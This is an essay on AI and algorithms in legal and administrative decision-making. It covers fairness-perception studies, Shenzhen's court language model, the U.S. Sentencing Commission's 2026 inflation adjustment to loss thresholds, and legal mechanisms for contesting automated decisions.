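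Judges can also reject a rule itself, as the judge in *Kimbrough* did with the 100-to-1 crack ratio. This is tolerable partly because each judge's disagreement affects only that judge's cases, so other judges and Congress can see how it works before they follow it. A model that rejected a rule might do so in every courtroom that used it. Designers therefore have good reason to keep a model from changing rules on its own, even if this makes it less able to correct an unjust one.

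*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) argues that AI could change what people want from courts. It distinguishes "equitable justice", in which judges use discretion and moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favors standardized procedures. A review in Jotwell, an online legal journal, notes that the paper treats the federal sentencing guidelines and the tables used to award disability benefits as earlier examples of codified justice. AI makes codified justice cheaper and makes it appear impartial. As courts use it more, people may come to see discretion as a costly flaw.

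Suppose a benefit office may cancel a debt when collecting it would be "against good conscience". If software can apply an income threshold more easily than that phrase, officials may propose replacing the phrase with a threshold. The new law would be easier to apply consistently, but it would no longer protect someone who has a very sick child and an income just above the threshold.

Re and Solow-Niederman worry that AI adjudication would make law harder to understand, too dependent on data, alienating and disillusioning. They consider several responses, including building equitable principles into the software and dividing the work between people and machines. Jotwell illustrates this division with video refereeing in football, where video generally settles whether a goal counts but the referee makes the final decision on whether a tackle deserves a penalty. Re and Solow-Niederman think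 the most promising response is for governments to do more to shape the market for these systems.

Their prediction predates today's language models, which can apply a vague standard without anyone first turning it into a table, and this should weaken the pressure to codify. But GPT-5's results suggest that a model may apply a flexible standard almost as rigidly as a rule. Decisions would then involve little discretion even though the written law still allowed it.

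The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha is more hopeful about using AI to assist judges. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), Smuha starts from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea of "poetic justice", in which a good judge knows the law but also recognizes each person's individuality and dignity, and uses emotion and imagination to understand the case. Smuha argues that generative AI could strengthen or weaken these abilities, depending on its design and use, and suggests "frictional" systems. A model could add friction by describing the case from the perspective of the side likely to lose before the judge decides. The judge would still have to imagine that side's perspective, but would have more material to draw on.

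### Do people feel that an algorithm sees them as individuals?

People's reactions to a procedure show what they think it leaves out, but can't establish whether it is just. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, told 199 working adults that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the process 4.92 for fairness when managers chose the workers and 4.21 when an algorithm did. They believed the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did but gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude. Newman and colleagues call this perceived reductionism, the belief that an algorithm reduces a person to numbers.

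They then told 1,654 employees of a large private university about a possible new system for deciding raises and layoffs. Employees rated a human resources team 3.52 and an algorithm 3.35, a much smaller gap. What the process emphasized mattered slightly more. Employees gave 3.58 to processes that emphasized qualities such as leadership and 3.30 to those that emphasized measures such as hours worked. An algorithm seemed fairer when employees were told it considered leadership, but it still scored lower than a team that considered the same things. Language models were not yet in wide use at the time, so people may react differently to a system that visibly discusses their work.

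In court, individualized judgment also involves a chance to speak. The Nation (2026) objects that robot judges are "just computing" and can't reproduce the feeling that someone has listened to your argument. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested this with stories in which a man loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is denied bail or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories varied in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man got a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

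Participants thought human proceedings were fairer overall. But a hearing raised the fairness ratings of both human and algorithmic judges, even though John's hearing with the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. An algorithm that offered a hearing or understandable reasoning could seem as fair as a human judge who did not. The remaining preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether John had a voice or the judge understood him.

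This is evidence against the claim that a hearing before a machine must feel meaningless. It is weaker evidence about real litigants, because the participants only read about John and had nothing at stake.

In a more troubling follow-up with 7,651 participants, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. This eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the human barely scrutinized the recommendation, though it closed the gap completely only among some groups, including White and conservative participants. An agency could therefore make a system seem fair by adding a reviewer who changes nothing, which is the false reassurance Green warned about.

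### Shenzhen's courts

The courts of Shenzhen, China, have used a language model in their daily work since June 2024. By June 2026 it had assisted in more than 600,000 cases, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. China's Supreme People's Court has added the system to a national platform, and 23 courts are trying it out. The number of cases measures how widely judges use the system, but not whether their decisions have improved.

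The system summarizes the facts and the points in dispute, suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, and drafts the reasons for the judgment. Eleven judges worked full-time to develop it. Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty judges and developers, told Yicai (第一财经) that the judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model then drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft. Official policy makes the judge responsible for the result.

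This reverses the arrangement in *Loomis*, where software produced a score and the judge supplied the reasons. It keeps the decision with a person but weakens one way judges catch their own mistakes. A judge who has to write out the reasons for a decision may find that they don't hold up. A model can write a persuasive draft for either side, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests showed, so a good draft is little evidence that the decision was right.

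Liu calls this possible effect an "echo of bias", in which a well-organized draft reinforces whatever error or prejudice the judge started with. Liu says there isn't yet enough evidence to confirm it, and thinks the system's benefits greatly outweigh its risks. One benefit that bears directly on individualized judgment is that the AI retains details that even careful notes can miss, according to an experienced judge in complex company cases who spoke to Liu.

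Other judges found it less useful. Those who hear small loan disputes saw little need for it because the cases require little reasoning, and some judges thought it couldn't handle the most complicated cases. In a survey of Chinese internet users, fewer than 20 percent were willing to trust language models in the justice system.

Posner and Saran report that private arbitrators have also begun to use language models for legal analysis. The case for AI is probably stronger in arbitration that relies only on documents, because a human arbitrator would not question witnesses either. Posner and Saran suggest letting AI resolve some low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results. But as the accident case shows, people can disagree about whether a legal test is mechanical. If designers decide that it is, a claimant may need a human reviewer to get unusual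 facts considered.

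## How can the discretion of designers be made answerable?

Designers are answerable to the extent that outsiders can find out what they chose, make them explain it, and get it changed. The U.S. Sentencing Commission and the company that sells COMPAS both write scoring rules that courts apply to thousands of defendants. The Commission publishes its rules, asks for comments before changing them, and gives Congress written reasons, while the company treats its formula as a trade secret. The Commission is more answerable than most designers, but not fully answerable.

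### One amendment, step by step

The guideline for fraud and theft adds offense levels according to how much money victims lost. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* notes that the loss amount usually matters more than any other figure in a white-collar case. The Commission had last adjusted the loss thresholds for inflation in 2015, so each year the same dollar loss represented a less serious crime.

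In June 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission published its proposed priorities for the coming year and invited comments. Its *Federal Register Notice of Final 2025-2026 Priorities* included the question of whether to simplify the loss table or adjust it for inflation. In December, the commissioners voted to publish a proposal for each. One would raise the thresholds in line with prices, and the other would cut the number of steps in the table so that courts would not have to calculate losses so precisely.

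The U.S. Sentencing Commission's staff then published estimates of the effects in the *Public Data Briefing* (2026). They estimated that the inflation adjustment would have lowered the offense level for 37 percent of the people sentenced under the fraud guideline in fiscal 2024. Using fewer steps would have lowered it for 46 percent, and doing both for 66 percent. The public could comment until February 10, 2026, and the Commission held hearings on February 17 and March 9.

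On April 16, the commissioners adopted the inflation adjustment but kept all the steps in the fraud table. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Register Notice* (2026), they sent the text and their reasons to Congress on April 30, with an effective date of November 1. An amendment needs no vote in Congress to take effect.

The published reasons are detailed enough for anyone to check the arithmetic. The U.S. Sentencing Commission multiplied each threshold by 1.36, because $1.36 in 2025 bought what $1.00 had bought in 2014. It then rounded the results using rules adapted from a 1990 statute on civil penalties. For example, the rules round amounts over $10,000 to the nearest $5,000 and amounts over $100,000 to the nearest $50,000.

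| Threshold | Old amount | Old amount × 1.36 | New amount | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, first increase (2 levels) | $6,500 | $8,840 | $9,000 | 38% |
| Fraud, 8 levels | $95,000 | $129,200 | $150,000 | 58% |
| Fraud, 10 levels | $150,000 | $204,000 | $200,000 | 33% |
| Robbery, first increase (1 level) | $20,000 | $27,200 | $25,000 | 25% |

Rounding changes some people's sentencing ranges. A fraud that cost its victims $140,000 used to add 8 levels. It would still add 8 if the Commission had adjusted only for inflation, but after rounding it adds 6, and two levels typically change a range by about a quarter. Rounding hurts a robber who takes $26,000, because it lowers the inflation-adjusted threshold below that amount. The Commission said it had used the same method in 2015, but did not explain why inflation should help the first person and not the second. Still, anyone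 with a calculator can find the problem, and anyone who noticed it in January could have raised it before the vote.

After the vote, the U.S. Sentencing Commission estimated in its *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessments for 2026 Guideline Amendments* (2026) that 1,680 people would have received shorter sentences if the new thresholds had applied in fiscal 2024. Of these, 1,209 were among the 5,236 people sentenced under the fraud guideline, and their average sentence would have fallen from 35 months to 28.

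### Where the Commission's own process falls short

When the U.S. Sentencing Commission lowers a sentencing range, the law requires it to decide whether people already in prison can benefit. According to its *Retroactivity Impact Analysis of Certain 2026 Amendments* (2026), applying the inflation adjustment retroactively would make 1,939 prisoners eligible for shorter sentences. Judges would not have to find any new facts, and if they granted every reduction in full, these prisoners' average sentence would fall from 139 months to 106.

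The U.S. Sentencing Commission decided not to ask for comments or hold a hearing on the question. Its *Federal Register Notice of Proposed 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) explains that three commissioners "may have voted in favor", one fewer than the law requires. Two people who each committed a $140,000 fraud could therefore have sentencing ranges about a quarter apart if one was sentenced just before the effective date and the other just after. The notice does not give the other commissioners' objections, so nobody outside the Commission can answer them.

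The U.S. Sentencing Commission had been more open the year before, when its *Federal Register Notice* (2025) invited comments on applying several changes to current prisoners. But consultation does not guarantee an answer. The Commission's minutes (2025) show that one of those proposals reached a meeting after public comment, a staff analysis and a hearing. The chair called for a motion, nobody made one, and the proposal failed.

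The vote in April 2026 also revealed little to outsiders about the commissioners' reasons. The transcript in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026) covers 20 minutes, in which the commissioners adopted seven amendments. Before each vote the chair asked for discussion, and there was none. The commissioners had presumably settled their differences in private and used the public vote only to ratify their decisions.

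The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendment to the Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2026), issued in August, would require the Commission to publish the minutes of its private meetings and the materials that commissioners receive beforehand. It would also let a representative of the federal public defenders take part in some meetings. The attorney general already has a nonvoting seat, so prosecutors have had access that defenders lacked. But the proposal would also raise the number of votes needed to help current prisoners from four to five. Only five commissioners were serving in April, so under that rule any one of them could have blocked such help.

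### What vendors and developers usually leave out

The company behind COMPAS faced few of these checks. It refused to disclose how it weighed the factors, and Daly quotes its description of the tool as "a proprietary instrument and a trade secret". In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also required judges to be warned that nobody had finished testing the tool on people in Wisconsin, and that such tools need constant monitoring as populations change. One justice wanted judges to go further and assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. These duties all fall on judges, who can't see the weights, and none requires the company to finish testing the tool on people in Wisconsin.

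Some designers are more open. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool whose factors and point values are public. Canada's federal government requires departments to publish an impact assessment before using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. But these documents do not include the instructions that a benefit office writes for its own claims, which may affect a claimant more. An agency that wanted to match the Commission would have to publish its instructions, name the model version it uses, and announce changes to either before they took effect.

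### Publication, comment and gaming

Publishing the rules exposes choices like the Commission's rounding, but not mistakes in the facts that people enter. Anyone could read the federal table in the 1980s and still not know that a prosecutor had left a gun out of a plea agreement. Publishing a trained model's weights is also less useful, because there may be billions of them that nobody can interpret. Outsiders learn more from the model's target, training data, threshold and test results.

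Designers often object that people will game a published rule. This is a serious problem when people can easily change the inputs, as with a questionnaire about attitudes or a program that looks for suspicious tax returns. It is less serious when the input is a past conviction, which nobody can change after learning how many points it carries. Where secrecy is justified, designers can still show the rule to a court or an independent auditor, so the risk of gaming does not justify hiding it from everyone.

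Comments are most useful before an agency signs a contract, while it can still choose a different target or refuse to buy the system. A welfare lawyer who read a plan to average yearly income over 26 fortnights might have predicted the false debts that Robodebt produced. But the people most affected by a system often have little time to read technical notices. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* describes an advisory group of formerly incarcerated people and their families that the Commission set up that year. The group gives some of them a regular way to comment.

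### Audits, appeals and exceptions

An audit that starts with a system's own inputs can miss the most important error. In the Robodebt example, an auditor who started from the income figure the program had averaged would confirm the woman's false debt, while one who started from her payslips would find that she owed nothing. An auditor of sentencing would likewise start with police reports, not guideline ranges, and follow cases through charging and plea bargaining. For a language model that reads case notes, the auditor could ask two caseworkers to write up the same interview and check whether the model treats both versions alike.

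Audits of this kind are expensive because someone has to collect the original records, and those records also contain decisions people made earlier. A sample of a few hundred cases may find a common error but will probably miss a rare one.

An appeal can correct a mistake in one person's case if the reviewer sees the original evidence and has the authority to change the result. It doesn't help people who don't appeal. If a reviewer cancels one false debt but the program keeps averaging income, other claimants can still get false debt notices. Agencies can reduce this problem by looking for others in the same position after a successful appeal.

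Exceptions need a similar procedure. Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception requires someone to ask whether a rule fits the person, but an agency also has to decide who may grant an exception and what evidence they need. If an official excuses a missed court date because the defendant was in custody elsewhere, recording the reason lets the agency treat the next defendant in that situation the same way. If officials grant enough exceptions for the same reason, the designers should probably add a field for it.

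Recorded reasons can also mislead. If officials explain only their departures, designers learn nothing about cases where officials followed bad recommendations. ICE used its supervisors' overrides to redesign its scores without evidence that the overrides were right. Designers therefore also need to know what happened to the people affected by the decisions.

### Data that outsiders can use

Federal courts must send the Commission five documents within 30 days of each judgment: the charges, the plea agreement, the presentence report, the judgment and the judge's statement of reasons. The Commission received documentation on 66,662 people sentenced in fiscal 2025. Anyone can download its data on individual cases, without names, back to 2002. Researchers used the Commission's data to challenge its conclusions about race after *Booker*.

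Some federal crimes have no sentencing guideline, and Merchant's *A World Without Federal Sentencing Guidelines* describes how little anyone knew about the sentences given for them. A federal judge gave Craig Morrison 300 months in prison for physically abusing his girlfriend's three-year-old son. His lawyer had found a few much shorter sentences in the same region, but the appeals court said only nationwide disparities mattered. The nationwide average for similar crimes was between 35 and 60 months, but neither the lawyers nor the judges knew this because the Sentencing Commission's public tools did not cover these cases.

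Merchant compiled the figures during a fellowship at the Commission. In almost every category, judges were harsher when they sentenced without a guideline than when they borrowed one written for a similar crime, and their sentences varied more. For child endangerment, some parents got two years and others fifteen, even after adjusting for severity. Judges chose whether to borrow a guideline, so the two groups of cases may have differed in ways the adjustments did not capture. Whatever the explanation, the missing data harmed Morrison, because he could not prove that his sentence was unusual.

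A person rated dangerous by a private risk tool is usually in Morrison's position. Without data on other people's scores and outcomes, they can say that their score seems wrong, but not that the tool treats similar people differently.

### What the law lets people contest

European data protection law gives people rights over individual decisions. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they have a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Under the first two, a person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

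The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. That puts legal duties on the designer of the score as well as on the lender.

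The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, was refused a ten-euro-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. The company must give any information it claims is a trade secret to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. Loomis got no comparable independent review of the secret weights.

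These rights let a person challenge how a rule applied to them, but not always the rule itself. The robber who took $26,000 could get a perfect explanation of his extra level and still have no way to challenge the rounding. The EU's AI Act deals more directly with designers, requiring providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and deciding eligibility for public benefits, to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Much of this documentation goes to regulators rather than the public. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

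Colorado's legislature passed an act in 2024 to give people the main reasons for an adverse AI decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review "if technically feasible". That condition weakens the right to appeal, because a company that builds a system without a way to review its decisions could try to claim that review isn't feasible. Legislators postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

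### Rules that allow a reasoned departure

Minnesota's sentencing guidelines are stricter than the federal guidelines have been since *Booker*, but they allow exceptions. Each sets a presumptive sentence, and a judge may generally go 15 percent below or 20 percent above it, so a presumptive sentence of 48 months allows anything from 41 to 57. To go outside that range, the judge must identify "substantial and compelling" circumstances and explain them in writing, and either side can appeal. Since *Blakely*, a defendant can also insist that a jury find the facts that justify a longer sentence. Minnesota thus kept its guidelines binding, much as Justice Stevens would have done with the federal guidelines in *Booker*.

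Courts in England and Wales must follow any relevant sentencing guideline unless doing so would be "contrary to the interests of justice". The guidelines typically sort an offense by the harm it caused and how much the offender was to blame, then give a starting point and a range for the sentence. The lists of aggravating and mitigating facts are not exhaustive, so a judge can consider something the designers did not anticipate.

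The Sentencing Council, which writes these guidelines, consults the public on drafts, and Parliament can overrule it. In 2025 the Council planned to tell courts they should normally get a presentence report on offenders from several groups, including ethnic minorities. Supporters thought the reports would give judges more information about people courts tended to treat more harshly. The government objected that the guideline would treat offenders differently because of race, and Parliament passed a law against basing such guidance on personal characteristics. Elected politicians made the final choice in public, though people still disagree about whether it was right.

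An agency could use AI in a similar way. The system's result would stand unless an official gave a specific reason to depart from it. That reason would have to be more informative than the two words "flight risk" that Kentucky accepted from its bail judges. A second person could review it, and the designers would have to respond to patterns in the departures. Designers would still control ordinary cases, and caseworkers could still change the facts they enter to get the result they want, as federal prosecutors did.

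### Cost, delay and reviews that change nothing

The Commission's budget, which also paid for training and research, was about $21.6 million in fiscal 2025. That is roughly $325 for each person sentenced, which is small compared with the cost of a year in prison. Spending on that scale would be a lot for a county that buys one risk tool, but agencies that use the same tool could share the cost of an audit. One thorough audit of a shared tool would protect more people than many superficial ones.

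Delay also harms people. The inflation adjustment took about 17 months from the first notice to its effective date, after the thresholds had stayed the same for a decade. In fiscal 2024 alone, 1,680 people would have had shorter sentences if the adjustment had already been in effect. Amendments need four votes no matter how many of the Commission's seven voting seats are filled. With five members serving, two can block a change. With four, any one can, and with three, the Commission can't adopt amendments at all. A designer who finds an error that is hurting people should be able to suspend the rule immediately and consult the public about its replacement afterwards.

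A human reviewer may also approve everything the system decides. A low reversal rate doesn't prove this, since the system may be right nearly every time. An agency can test its reviewers by giving them files with known errors, such as a debt calculated from the wrong income, and counting how many errors they catch. If reviewers miss most of the errors, the agency needs to give them more time, better evidence or more authority before it tells claimants that a person checks each decision.
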